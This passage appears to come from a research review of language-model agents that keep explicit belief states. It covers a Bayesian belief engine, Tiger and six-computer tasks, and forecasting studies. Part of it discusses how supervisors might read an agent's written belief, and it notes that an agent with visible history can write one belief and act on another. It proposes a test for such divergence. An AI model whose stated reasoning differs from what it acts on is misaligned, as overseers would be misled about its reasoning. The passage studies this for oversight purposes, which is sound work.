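In Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, an ordinary program, not the language model, updates the belief. The program stores a probability for every state. After each action and observation, it applies Bayes' rule and writes the new probabilities into a fresh prompt, and the language model picks the next action. The model never sees the history, so two histories that lead to the same belief always produce the same prompt. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the combined system acts on the belief alone. The proof fails if the prompt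 also includes the history, and it doesn't show that the model will choose good actions.

This is the outside program that helped GPT-4o win 95% of its Tiger games. In a second run of the same setup, done for a separate comparison, GPT-4o won only 21 of 25. An agent that always waited for a lead of two growls would win about 97% of the time, so GPT-4o probably made some bad choices despite having correct probabilities.

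The version that kept its belief in words was also a weak baseline. It never listened before opening a door, and the scoring program recorded its belief as even odds every time, which is also what the program recorded when it couldn't find usable numbers in the text.

A larger task had six computers, each either vulnerable or secure. The agent could attack a computer or run an unreliable scan on it. The agent with a verbal belief averaged 7.87 points, and the agent with the engine averaged −2.80. The uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily, so neither agent was clearly better, but the abstract's claim that the engine improved results on both tasks doesn't hold.

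Chattopadhayay and Halder put more weight on consistency. They compared the model's actions after different histories that should lead to the same belief. The verbal agent's actions differed slightly more than those of the agent using the engine. With the engine, the prompts in each pair were identical, so any difference was sampling noise. In a quarter of the pairs, that noise was at least five times the verbal agent's median difference.

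The engine works only if someone supplies the states and probabilities. For the six computers there were 64 states, so a full transition table for one action would have 4,096 entries. If the numbers are wrong, the engine can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still produce a wrong belief. Suppose its designer sets the reliability of a growl at 85% when it is really 65%. After two growls from the left, the engine calculates a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, when it should be about 0.78. Opening the right-hand door at that point would lose almost 15 points on average.

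Language models might help supply the missing probabilities. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tries to learn them from records of past interactions and a language model's prior knowledge. However, Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that, for real events, having a model estimate the likelihood of each piece of evidence and then applying Bayes' rule gave less accurate forecasts than letting the model write the new probability itself.

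A separate belief can also be unreadable. *LAMB* (2026) trains a module that replaces the history with a fixed set of vectors, each representing a hypothesis, with weights that add up to one. Researchers would need a probe to find out what the hypotheses are.

### When the agent can't see its history

If the history is withheld and an agent's only record of the past is its written belief, two histories that produce the same text must give the same action probabilities. In the file-lock task, an agent whose belief omits beta.log could only guess the file's lock status or check it. By reading the belief, a supervisor can therefore set an upper limit on what the agent could be using from its past, apart from any recent observation the software also shows it, which can't be done with probes.

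This is a limit on the agent's information and may not match its belief. An agent that reads "beta.log started locked and has flipped twice" still has to work out that the file is locked, and it may get this wrong. A correct belief also doesn't guarantee a good action. In the games with hidden information, adding the decoded belief to the prompt didn't reliably raise the models' payoffs.

Withholding the history also changes the agent. R1 made its Mastermind error because it couldn't look back at its guesses. Its written belief therefore explains that error but is poor evidence of what R1 would have believed with the full history. Withholding the history may do little harm on some tasks. Murphy compared a forecasting agent that kept its full history with one that kept only its latest belief, action and result, and found no clear difference in accuracy.

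### When the history stays visible

If the history stays in the prompt, the agent can write one belief and act on another. Lidayan and colleagues also tested this arrangement and found that R1 often ignored its written belief and worked out a new one from the history. In one Wordle game, the written belief already gave the word as S_ART, with only the second letter unknown. R1 went back through its guesses, concluded that the last letter was unknown, questioned where the T had come from, and eventually reached S_ART again. If it had stopped before then, it would have acted on a different belief from the one it had written.

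Asking an agent to state a belief can still change what it does. Murphy's agent searches the web before forecasting events, and at each step it can write a probability with the evidence for and against. On a scale where chance scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, adding this belief to the visible history raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. GPT-5.4's score changed by −0.4, which could be chance. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ. The written belief may have led to better searches or steadier forecasts, and either could happen even if the agent didn't treat it as its only view of the question.

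Researchers could test whether an agent relies on its written belief by changing one fact in it and leaving the history alone. If the belief now lists beta.log as unlocked while the history implies that it is locked, an agent that moves the file is following the belief. An agent that leaves the file alone may have rebuilt its view from the history, in which case the supervisor was reading a belief that the agent didn't use.
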